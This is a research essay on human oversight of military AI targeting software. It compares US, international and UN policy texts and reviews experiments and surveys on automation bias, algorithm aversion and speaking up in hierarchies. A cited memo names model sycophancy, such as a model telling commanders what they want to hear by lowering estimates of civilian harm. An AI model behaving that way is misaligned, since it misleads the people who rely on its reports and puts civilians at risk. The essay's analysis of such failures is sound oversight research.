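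The department's five ethical principles for AI also cover analysts who fall outside the directive. The directive reproduces these principles, but they refer to the department's AI capabilities in general. Under the first, personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for their use of AI. Under another, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. An analyst could cite these principles when asking how the software reached its label, but the principles include no procedure for asking.

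Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to amend the directive so that the department names one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. The department would keep readable records of the system's reasoning and conduct mandatory legal reviews of decision-support software.

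The requirement to review every target is the most ambitious of these. If an analyst, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander each spent one minute on each of 1,000 targets, the reviews would take a total of almost 67 working hours. Maven's designers hope to support about 1,000 decisions in one hour. The requirement would therefore either slow targeting a great deal or lead the four reviewers to approve targets without properly examining them.

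The effect of naming one accountable person may depend on who is named. If the department named the most junior person who touched the target, it would be building Elish's moral crumple zone into policy. If it named a commander with the power to slow things down, that commander would have a strong reason to hear doubts. The records of reasoning would help anyone who objects, since a specific claim about a truck is easier to dispute than a bare label, but only if they reflected how the system actually reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to buy systems whose records are faithful and whose makers declare what they can't explain.

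Their memo also recommends teaching operators, commanders and technical staff about automation bias, confirmation bias and how models fail. The failures it lists include sycophancy, in which a model gives its users the answer they want, such as a lower estimate of civilian harm. An analyst who questions such an estimate may contradict both the software and a commander who was pleased with it. The memo does not propose what should happen if the commander then disagrees with the analyst.

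### The Political Declaration on training

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers decision support much more clearly. Its description of AI includes "generating recommendations" and entirely digital tasks, so software that only advises is within its scope. The United States promoted the declaration, and 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023).

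Under the provision closest to the analyst's problem, states should train personnel who use military AI, or who approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that fit the context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This clearly includes analysts. It probably includes commanders too, although a commander who approves only the strikes a system recommends, and not the use of the system itself, might not seem to need the training. A state that took the provision seriously would train both, because an analyst who has learned where the software fails will struggle to persuade an untrained commander.

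The *Political Declaration* mentions automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, but not algorithm aversion, or trusting it too little. A course devoted to automation bias could leave people distrusting everything on the screen. The declaration refers to capabilities as well as limitations, which leaves room for a better course that teaches people when to rely on the software and when not to. Trials are needed to find out whether any such course changes behaviour.

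The declaration is weaker in form than the directive. Each measure describes what states "should" do. The endorsing states declare that they "will" implement the measures, which is a firmer commitment, but the text provides for no inspections or penalties. They also promise to release "appropriate information" about implementation, and each government can decide what is appropriate. Like the directive, the declaration calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It does not give junior officers any means of challenging senior ones.

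### The United Nations text

Drafts from United Nations talks also mention automation bias, but they cover a different class of systems, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, 128 states have joined the convention, which regulates or bans weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS spent three years on a set of elements for a possible agreement.

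The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, a working draft from 18 December, would have states take unspecified measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also calls for understandable interfaces and for training operators and those in the responsible chain of command. But it applies only to weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator".

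A weapon still meets this definition if a person sets the parameters of its target beforehand, but presumably not if a person approves each target. The clause on automation bias might therefore not cover a system whose targets are approved, even if each approval is a single hurried click. This is odd, because people who approve a machine's suggestions are especially exposed to that bias. The clause would still be useful for crews who supervise an autonomous weapon and have to decide whether to stop it.

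The December draft also includes something close to a reporting channel. Under it, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. This is stronger wording than in the clause on automation bias, which uses only "should". But the requirement covers only incidents, so if an analyst stops a strike on a water tanker at the last moment, nobody would have to record how the software went wrong or how close the staff came to following it. An armed force would learn more if it also recorded near misses.

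That draft is now out of date. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later rolling text from June 2026, draft reports from July and September, and a final report, which the group adopted by consensus during the night of 4 to 5 September. The July draft contained requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) linked these requirements to the legal ban on indiscriminate attacks. Days before the group adopted the final report, Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep them, and to keep the requirement for a chain of command in which a human can assess legal duties and ethical considerations.

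States cut much of this from the final text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for compliance with the law, but no longer refers to explainability, traceability, predictability, reliability or ethical considerations. It attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. Its list of deletions does not include the clause on automation bias, which is weak evidence that the clause survived. The loss of explainability matters for speaking up because operators who know nothing about a model's reasons can offer only a hunch. If they know that the model relied on a truck's outline, for example, they can point out that tankers have the same outline.

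Governments disagreed about how much an international text should prescribe. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says several states pressed for binding language on human judgement and control. The United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters. Russia's delegate argued that existing law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Another United Nations transcript records that Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

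The text is not currently binding. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to "develop" an instrument. They chose that word because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol. Even a binding protocol would do little for an analyst using Maven unless states widened the definition.

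### Who may question, how, and with what protection

The table compares the texts on the points that matter most to someone with doubts. It uses the December 2025 draft for the United Nations talks. It also includes the amendments that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, which are not policy.

| Text | Who may question | Through which channel | With what protection | Whether the decision waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
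| Department of Defense directive | Commanders and operators of weapon systems; senior reviewers | Controls on the weapon; senior review of some autonomous weapons | None stated | Development and fielding wait for any required review; a strike does not wait for a colleague's doubt |
| *Political Declaration* | Personnel who use military AI or approve its use, through their own judgement | None stated | None stated | No rule, though states should be able to deactivate a faulty system |
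| GGE on LAWS draft | A human in the chain of command, who assesses legal duties | Internal reporting of incidents | None stated | No rule, though people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways proposals | Operators, who review each AI-generated target | Review at each stage, with records of the system's reasoning | None stated | Probably, because each stage needs a review |

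The column on protection is the emptiest. This may only be because governments put their rules on reprisals and software in separate documents. But a procedure for reporting misconduct would suit the analyst poorly, because doubting a label does not accuse anyone of misconduct. The analyst needs assurance about being wrong in front of a superior, which is much more ordinary. Since most doubts in the earlier worked example were mistaken, a rule that protected only correct objections would leave most objectors unprotected.

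The texts also give operators more power over machines than over officers' decisions. Under the US directive, a weapon that can't carry out an engagement as intended must stop or get a person's input. No equivalent provision requires an approving officer to stop when an analyst reports that a targeted truck looks like a tanker. Such a provision wouldn't be especially hard to draft. It could let anyone who works on a target report contrary evidence until the weapon is released, require the approving officer to acknowledge the report before going ahead, and bar penalties for good-faith mistakes. Commanders would still decide, and they could make exceptions for air defence and other tasks where there isn't time, provided they did so before the shift began.

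The declaration covers recommendation software and names automation bias but has no means of enforcement, while the directive sets mandatory rules for a very large military but may not cover that software. Someone who read only the strongest passages of each could greatly overestimate how well an analyst in a targeting cell is protected.

### Why written permission does not show behaviour

Even a perfect rule shows only what an armed force has promised, and is only indirect evidence of what its people do. A service can certify that every operator has completed a course without knowing whether any of them would interrupt a colonel. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, claim that oversight of military AI already meets the requirement for a human in the loop on paper, but that incentives, automation bias and the systems' opacity undermine it in practice. Oliverio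 (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 worried that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. These are informed judgements about how rules fail, and they don't measure how often that happens.

Part of the problem is that existing rules mostly affect whether operators notice errors. In the earlier invented example, the team stops 16 of 100 errors. If training raised the number operators notice from 50 to 75, but they still voiced only 40% of their doubts, the team would stop 24. Operators would say nothing about 45 of the 75 errors they noticed.

 

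A rule affects those 45 only if people believe it. An analyst who has read that questions are welcome, but has watched a captain suffer for asking one, will probably give more weight to what happened to the captain. Conversely, a unit with no written rule may question its software freely because its commander has always thanked people for doing so.

An absence of complaints could mean that the software made no errors, that nobody noticed them or that nobody dared to mention them, so counting complaints won't distinguish these units. Exercises would provide better evidence if organisers planted known errors and compared what operators privately noticed with what they told the commander. For real operations, logs of every change to a target, which Palantir advertises for its targeting board, could supply some of this evidence. They could show how often an analyst rejected a label and whether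 the approving officer paused, but not the doubts that an analyst never entered.

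## Experiments on whether people follow wrong machine advice

In these experiments, researchers plant the wrong recommendations themselves, so they can count how often people accept them. Experiments with members of the public and with military cadets have reported rates from about 4% to about 75%. Cadets and civilians seem to differ, but most of that range probably comes from differences in how hard the advice was to check and in what the researchers counted.

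### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants used features such as the wing tips and tail to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

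In each of the ten trials that followed, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. A "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had gone through "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was right. In about one in nine trials, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

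Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after advice. They had no general preference for machines. A well-tested human persuaded them most often of all the advisers, but they listened more to an algorithm than to a person when the adviser was still in testing. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those with a perfect practice score.

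Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in what participants knew about AI. They combined quiz answers, exposure to the subject and practical experience into an index of "AI background". The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

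The curve alone can't show that the novices were averse to AI while the experts were well calibrated. It also counts changes from a wrong answer to correct advice, and the experts changed their answers even less often than the novices did. The top of the curve is also based on few people, as only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

The participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence. When those with the least AI background changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change improved the answer only about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them choose which advice to take, though people who know about AI may differ from others in many ways that the index doesn't measure.

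The curve may not apply well to users of the Maven Smart System, even though many are new to it and might be near the peak. The index measures general familiarity with AI, and an analyst could know a lot about machine learning without knowing that one particular model mistakes tankers for launchers. The rise from 20% to 25% is also fairly small.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same ten trials to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus of 0.1% of the course marks, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

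They concentrated on the easier trials with AI advice because participants could check the advice against the picture in those trials. In the harder trials, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
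| Rejected correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The 3.9% is a share of all 516 trials, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often cadets followed wrong advice when they received it. Kahn and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to trials with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI. In that analysis, cadets followed the advice about one time in 12, still less often than civilians.

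The figures for rejecting correct advice are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues treat them as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals suggest they included other trials too. Half of the cadets' 2,360 trials were easier, and about 44% came with AI advice, which gives roughly 519 easier trials with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, the AI would have contradicted the cadets in only about half of these.

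If the analysis includes every easier trial with AI advice, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Most of the 229 "rejections" could then be cases where the cadet's answer already matched the AI's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The similarity between 44.4% and 45.1% is therefore poor evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms.

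Another problem is that the paper gives two different sets of switching rates. In the text, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and civilians 11.6%, but the summary tables give 14% and 23%. Cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as civilians in both sets, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute rates.

By the rates in the text, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians hardly distinguished between them (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but in this experiment the advice was right half the time under either description. The cadets were responding to an uninformative claim about reliability, and they might respond in the same way to a software company that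 overstates its testing.

### Whether military training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets did better because West Point teaches them about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences, but they say they can't prove it. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point; the academy chose them, and they then chose to take part in the study. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the civilians. The cadets also came from one institution, while the civilians came from nine countries.

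The surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools spread widely in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person probably still knows little about AI. The first point holds for the pictures, but half the task is deciding whether to believe an algorithm, and people who have seen a chatbot make things up may be slower to believe one.

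Skill at the task is perhaps the best rival explanation. The civilians were right in only 52% of the practice trials, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets were right in 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with a first answer when an adviser disagrees, so the cadets had much more reason to stick with theirs. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, which should deal with some of this, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill.

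An armed force would want to know which explanation is right before spending money on training. If general lessons about AI protect people from wrong advice, every officer could take the same course. If skill at recognising aircraft protects them, an analyst who looks for missile launchers needs more practice telling launchers from water tankers in pictures, and a course on machine learning might add little.

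The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. When participants received no advice, they had no second chance to answer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people overlook what a machine fails to flag.

### What cadets and officers say about AI

The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues scored each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. The statement that AI has many beneficial uses scored 87.7 among cadets and 72.5 among civilians, and the statement that AI is dangerous scored 36.2 among cadets and 16.2 among civilians. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans (26.6), while more cadets disagreed than agreed (−6.9).

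An overall trust score does not show any of this. The cadets averaged 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the civilians averaged 0.59. A person's score also did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. A commander who learns from a survey that a targeting cell's analysts have "moderate trust" in the software therefore still knows very little about how they will treat its errors.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers similar questions to study their trust in AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe imaginary systems, vary their features at random and see which features change people's answers. According to an earlier abstract, *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025), he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023.

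In a related article, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and what oversight regulated it. Lushenko varied nine attributes, including how a system was used and for what outcomes, according to the Modern War Institute's printing of the article.

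The headline of an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), adds that officers can approve technologies they don't trust, and calls this a serious problem. This is especially relevant to human oversight because the officer's approval conceals their doubt from everyone else. These surveys can't show how often officers approve real recommendations they distrust, since the officers judged descriptions of systems and had no errors to catch.

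Stated distrust may not protect people from a machine's influence either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months doing command-and-control exercises, 41 with a humanoid robot as their adviser and 21 with a human. The cadets then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

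Each cadet first chose alone. The adviser then recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share was 48.8% among cadets advised by the robot and 47.6% among those advised by the human. Next the adviser recommended protecting civilians even if more people died in total, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. Yet several cadets had sharply criticised the robot in their written explanations, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

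The study doesn't show automation bias, because the dilemma had no correct answer. A cadet could find "fewest deaths" a good reason without trusting whoever gave it. Every cadet received advice, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their minds if simply asked again. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between robot and human. Still, an analyst who calls the software useless may be giving its suggestions some weight.

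### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more deference than the cadet experiment. Participants played a drone operator and saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

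The robot randomly agreed with participants half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of whether they were right. In the first experiment, 135 people interacted with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. In the second, 423 people did the task online with one of three virtual robots and reversed their identification in 67.3% of such cases. Because most initial identifications were correct, these reversals lowered accuracy. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

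A humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants changed 67.9% of their answers when the most humanlike robot disagreed with them, and 65.1% when the disagreement came from a machine that used a text box. Their view of the robot's ability mattered more. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who thought it more capable changed their answers more often.

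Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to trust unreliable AI too much. They point out that the robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and that its random behaviour might have revealed that it was unreliable. But participants never learned which answers were right, so the only clue to the randomness was how often the robot disagreed with them. Suppose a participant was right 72% of the time and the robot was right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would have disagreed in about four of the 12 trials. The random robot disagreed in about six. Hardly anyone could tell the two robots apart after a dozen trials, and deferring to one that was right 90% of the time would have been sensible.

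Participants also couldn't look at the evidence again and had only a fading memory of a symbol, whereas an analyst who doubts a yellow box on Maven's map can return to the picture or call up radar. Holbrook and colleagues admit that the task doesn't resemble real military target identification, and they want the work repeated with military personnel. The experiment is more relevant when the evidence is no longer available, such as when a drone feed drops out just after the software labels a vehicle.

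Holbrook's results are closer to those of the aircraft experiment than the percentages suggest, because the two use different measures. Holbrook's percentages count only trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while the 23% for the aircraft experiment covers all trials with advice. The adviser disagreed in about half of those trials, so if people almost never changed an answer after it agreed with them, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements. Members of the public therefore deferred quite often in both experiments, and somewhat more when they couldn't check the advice.

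Participants in Holbrook's study rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who kept their answer had started at about 66, and those who switched to the robot's answer had started at about 49. In the first experiment, those who switched were no more confident afterwards, so they had adopted the robot's answer without much belief in it. If an analyst does the same, a commander will see a target that the software recommended and the analyst validated, and will not know that the analyst is close to undecided. Asking analysts to rate their confidence with each validation might reveal this, provided they felt able to enter a low rating.

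### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The experiments closest to real targeting had the opposite result. Schneier quotes the abstract of a study in which researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion.

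This study resembles a targeting cell much more closely than experiments with students and flashing symbols do, and it should make people more cautious about assuming that soldiers approve whatever the software suggests. But "aversion" may be the wrong word for some of what happened. An officer might accept that the software has correctly found an enemy commander and still refuse the strike because the commander is in a crowded building. That would be a judgement about how many civilian deaths the target could justify, and it would not require any distrust of the software.

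Holbrook's participants behaved somewhat similarly. Those who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their answer than those who had first identified enemies. People in both studies seem to have been harder to persuade when following the advice would kill civilians. If the same is true in a real strike cell, the water tanker's driver could be in more danger on a deserted road than in a town, because nothing around the truck would prompt anyone to look twice. This is a guess from two very different studies, but researchers could test it by showing people the same mislabelled truck at different places on a map.

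### Language models and time pressure

None of these experiments used a language model, which can give its reasons in fluent prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people use one while they reason. Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), nearly 10,000 trials. The participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

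Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece for Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) reports that participants followed the AI about three quarters of the time when it was wrong, and felt more confident in their answers even after it had misled them. He adds that a 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty AI.

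Tripling the odds of following the AI less than triples the probability. It would raise a 50% chance to 75%, and a 75% chance to 90%. The increase fits the earlier model of effort, in which people defer more as checking takes more effort. The aircraft experiment gives weaker support. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder trials, but those trials also hid more of the aircraft, so the shorter deadline may not have been the cause.

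The puzzle results suggest that people sometimes defer even when they can check the answer, contrary to one reassuring reading of Holbrook's study. Anyone who doubted the AI's answer about the bat and ball could have added up the prices. But many people get such puzzles wrong without any help, so some of those who followed the AI would have been wrong anyway. The participants were also ordinary people with far less at stake than an analyst who works with targets every day. Gupta applies the findings directly to war, which goes further than the experiments support. They do give armed forces a good reason to run the same test under a realistic deadline, using an intelligence summary with a planted error.

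### Accountability and blame

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether raising the stakes makes people check more carefully. Participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than the others. This also fits the model of effort, because a person who must answer for a wrong decision has more to gain from checking.

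The participants who improved were accountable for getting things right, so the result doesn't show that every kind of accountability helps. An operator who mainly fears being asked "Why did you overrule the system?" has a reason to follow the system, as the blame-asymmetry theory predicts. To get the benefit that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found, a commander would have to question people who accepted a wrong recommendation as closely as people who rejected a right one.

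It is still unclear whether military investigators do so. Neither the cadet experiments nor Holbrook's measured how anyone judged the participants afterwards, so the most direct measurements of blame for overriding an AI still come from the medical studies. The doctor in those studies always gave some dose, whereas someone deciding on a strike can choose to do nothing.

The blame an officer receives for wrongly overriding a machine may depend on whether the officer fires or holds fire. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Tossell and colleagues cite evidence that people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. Suppose that software labels a truck as a launcher, and an officer overrides it and holds fire. If the truck is a launcher and kills friendly troops, the officer has harmed people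 only by not acting. Suppose instead that the software labels the truck as a tanker, and the officer overrides it and fires. If the driver was a civilian, the officer has both overridden the machine and acted, and will probably receive the most blame.

So officers may be judged less harshly for overriding a recommendation to strike than for overriding a recommendation to hold fire. That would be good for civilians, but it may not be true in armed forces, where officers could regard a failure to protect their own troops as the worse offence. An experiment could test this by giving serving investigators written incidents with the same number of deaths, and varying separately whether the officer fired and whether the officer followed the software. If researchers varied only one of these, they could mistake investigators' disapproval of firing for disapproval of overriding.

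### No superior to contradict

In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants made the final decision. They could reject the advice with a click or a sentence, nobody of higher rank had already accepted it, and a wrong answer had no effect on their careers. The cadets identifying aircraft earned their bonus for completing the survey, regardless of whether their answers were right. These experiments test whether people notice wrong advice and whether they follow it, but not whether they speak up about it.

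Tossell's cadets knew their human adviser after working together for three months. But the adviser had no authority over them, and they recorded their disagreement in a survey. One cadet explained rejecting the adviser's recommendation with the words "He's an idiot," which few analysts would write about a major in a targeting file.

This omission matters more when people keep more of their doubts to themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time. If we generously assume that they noticed the error in all the other cases, equally good analysts would notice 92 of 100 wrong recommendations. If those analysts voiced 40% of their doubts and the commander heeded 80% of the doubts they voiced, as in the first case of the earlier invented example, the team would stop only about 29 of the 100 errors.

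A team might also do better than its members do alone. A colleague may spot what an analyst missed, and an analyst who expects to explain a target to a major may examine the picture more carefully. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to study what happens under standing procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. A small change to the aircraft task would also test whether people speak up. Participants would record a private answer, learn that a senior officer had already accepted the AI's identification, and then report to that officer. The researchers could count the participants who privately wrote "friendly" but told the officer "enemy".

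## Field studies and surveys of speaking up in hierarchical teams

Outside the laboratory, an operator who doubts a recommendation usually has a superior to contradict. Researchers have asked factory workers, nurses, airline crews and, less often, military staff whether they speak up at work, and if not, why not. People in hierarchies keep many safety concerns to themselves, but they seem to withhold fewer in teams where they expect a fair hearing. Little of this evidence comes from armed forces and none of the main studies involved AI, so it applies only by analogy to an analyst and a yellow box.

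### How researchers measure psychological safety

The best-known measure of psychological safety is the seven-item questionnaire in Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Team members rate how far they agree with statements such as that it is safe to take a risk on the team, that no teammate would deliberately undermine their efforts, or that the team often holds mistakes against people. Agreeing with the last statement lowers the score. An armed force would probably need to reword the statement about risk, because soldiers may take it to mean physical danger rather than the risk of looking foolish. Swain and colleagues list three other short scales in common use, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

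Psychological safety is a shared belief, so agreement among team members matters as well as their average score. If five analysts all score 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, they share a middling view of their team. If they score 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, the average is also 4, but two of them may be afraid to speak up. Researchers check for agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between teams.

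In Edmondson's data, the intraclass correlation was 0.39 for psychological safety and 0.04 for job involvement, which is a more individual matter. Teammates therefore agreed to some degree about how psychologically safe their team was, but about 60% of the variation was between members of the same team or was measurement noise. A targeting cell with a good average score could easily include a junior analyst who feels unsafe.

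### Factory teams and hospital wards

Edmondson gave the questionnaire to 51 teams (427 members) at a manufacturer of office furniture. She wanted to know whether psychologically safer teams showed more "learning behaviour", which includes asking for help, seeking feedback, talking about errors and trying new methods. Two or three managers outside each team also rated its learning and performance, so she could check the teams' views of themselves.

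The correlation between psychological safety and learning behaviour was 0.80 when team members rated both, but 0.60 when outside managers rated the learning. Psychological safety therefore accounted for 64% of the variation in learning behaviour between teams in the first case and 36% in the second (the squares of the correlations). The correlation with performance also fell, from 0.72 to 0.47, when managers did the rating.

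The managers may have missed some of what the teams did, but part of the gap is probably that people who like their team give it high marks for everything. Surveys have this basic weakness when the same people report both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In Edmondson's study, this bias could have nearly doubled the apparent importance of psychological safety for learning. Few researchers have outside ratings to compare with the team members' own.

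Psychological safety was still the best predictor of learning behaviour after Edmondson accounted for the leader's coaching, the team's resources and the members' confidence in their team's ability. Once she included learning behaviour in the calculation, the separate link between psychological safety and performance was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that safety helped performance only through learning. For a targeting cell, this would mean that feeling safe helps prevent bad strikes only if it leads somebody to ask a question or admit a mistake.

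Edmondson surveyed the teams only once, so she couldn't tell whether feeling safe led people to discuss their mistakes more, or whether they came to feel safe because they discussed a mistake and nobody punished them. A good leader could also produce both. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, an online summary of her paper, notes that she acknowledged these limits, and also that her data could not conclusively separate psychological safety from trust.

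According to Psych Safety, one team she visited, which stained furniture parts, used to respond to criticism by looking for a fault to hold against the critic. Later they thanked people who pointed out drips on a finished part. They also showed parts to outsiders without saying what worried them.

A targeting cell could easily copy that last habit. An analyst who doubts a label could show a colleague the picture without the yellow box and ask what the vehicle is. The colleague would give an independent opinion, and the analyst wouldn't have to accuse anyone of a mistake to get it.

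Edmondson had already found large differences between hospital teams in a study published in 1996. Some patient-care teams openly discussed medication errors, while members of others kept quiet about errors they knew of. A nurse in one team said that drug mistakes were so serious that you were never afraid to tell the manager, but a nurse in another said, "You get put on trial!"

Both nurses worked in the same hospital, presumably under much the same reporting rules. If armed forces are similar, people under the same service-wide policy could speak up in one cell and stay silent in the next. The first nurse also saw the danger of the drugs as a reason to speak up, so high stakes do not necessarily make people defensive, although they may where colleagues treat every mistake as a crime.

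### Silence among airline crews

In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 airline crew members about occasions when they had a safety concern to raise. The crew members reported staying silent on half of those occasions.

*Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog post that collects readings on the subject, gives the study's figures by rank. These second-hand figures deserve some caution, but they average about 52%, the overall rate of speaking up given in the post, and the order of the ranks matches the abstract of the original paper. A purser is the head of the cabin crew. The percentages for reasons for silence add up to more than 100 because people could give several reasons for one remembered silence.

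| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 261 | 334 | 307 | 849 |
| How often they spoke up, from 0 (never) to 100 (always) | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| Silent for fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Silent for fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Silent because it seemed futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Silent because safety seemed to conflict with efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
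| Silent because of time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |

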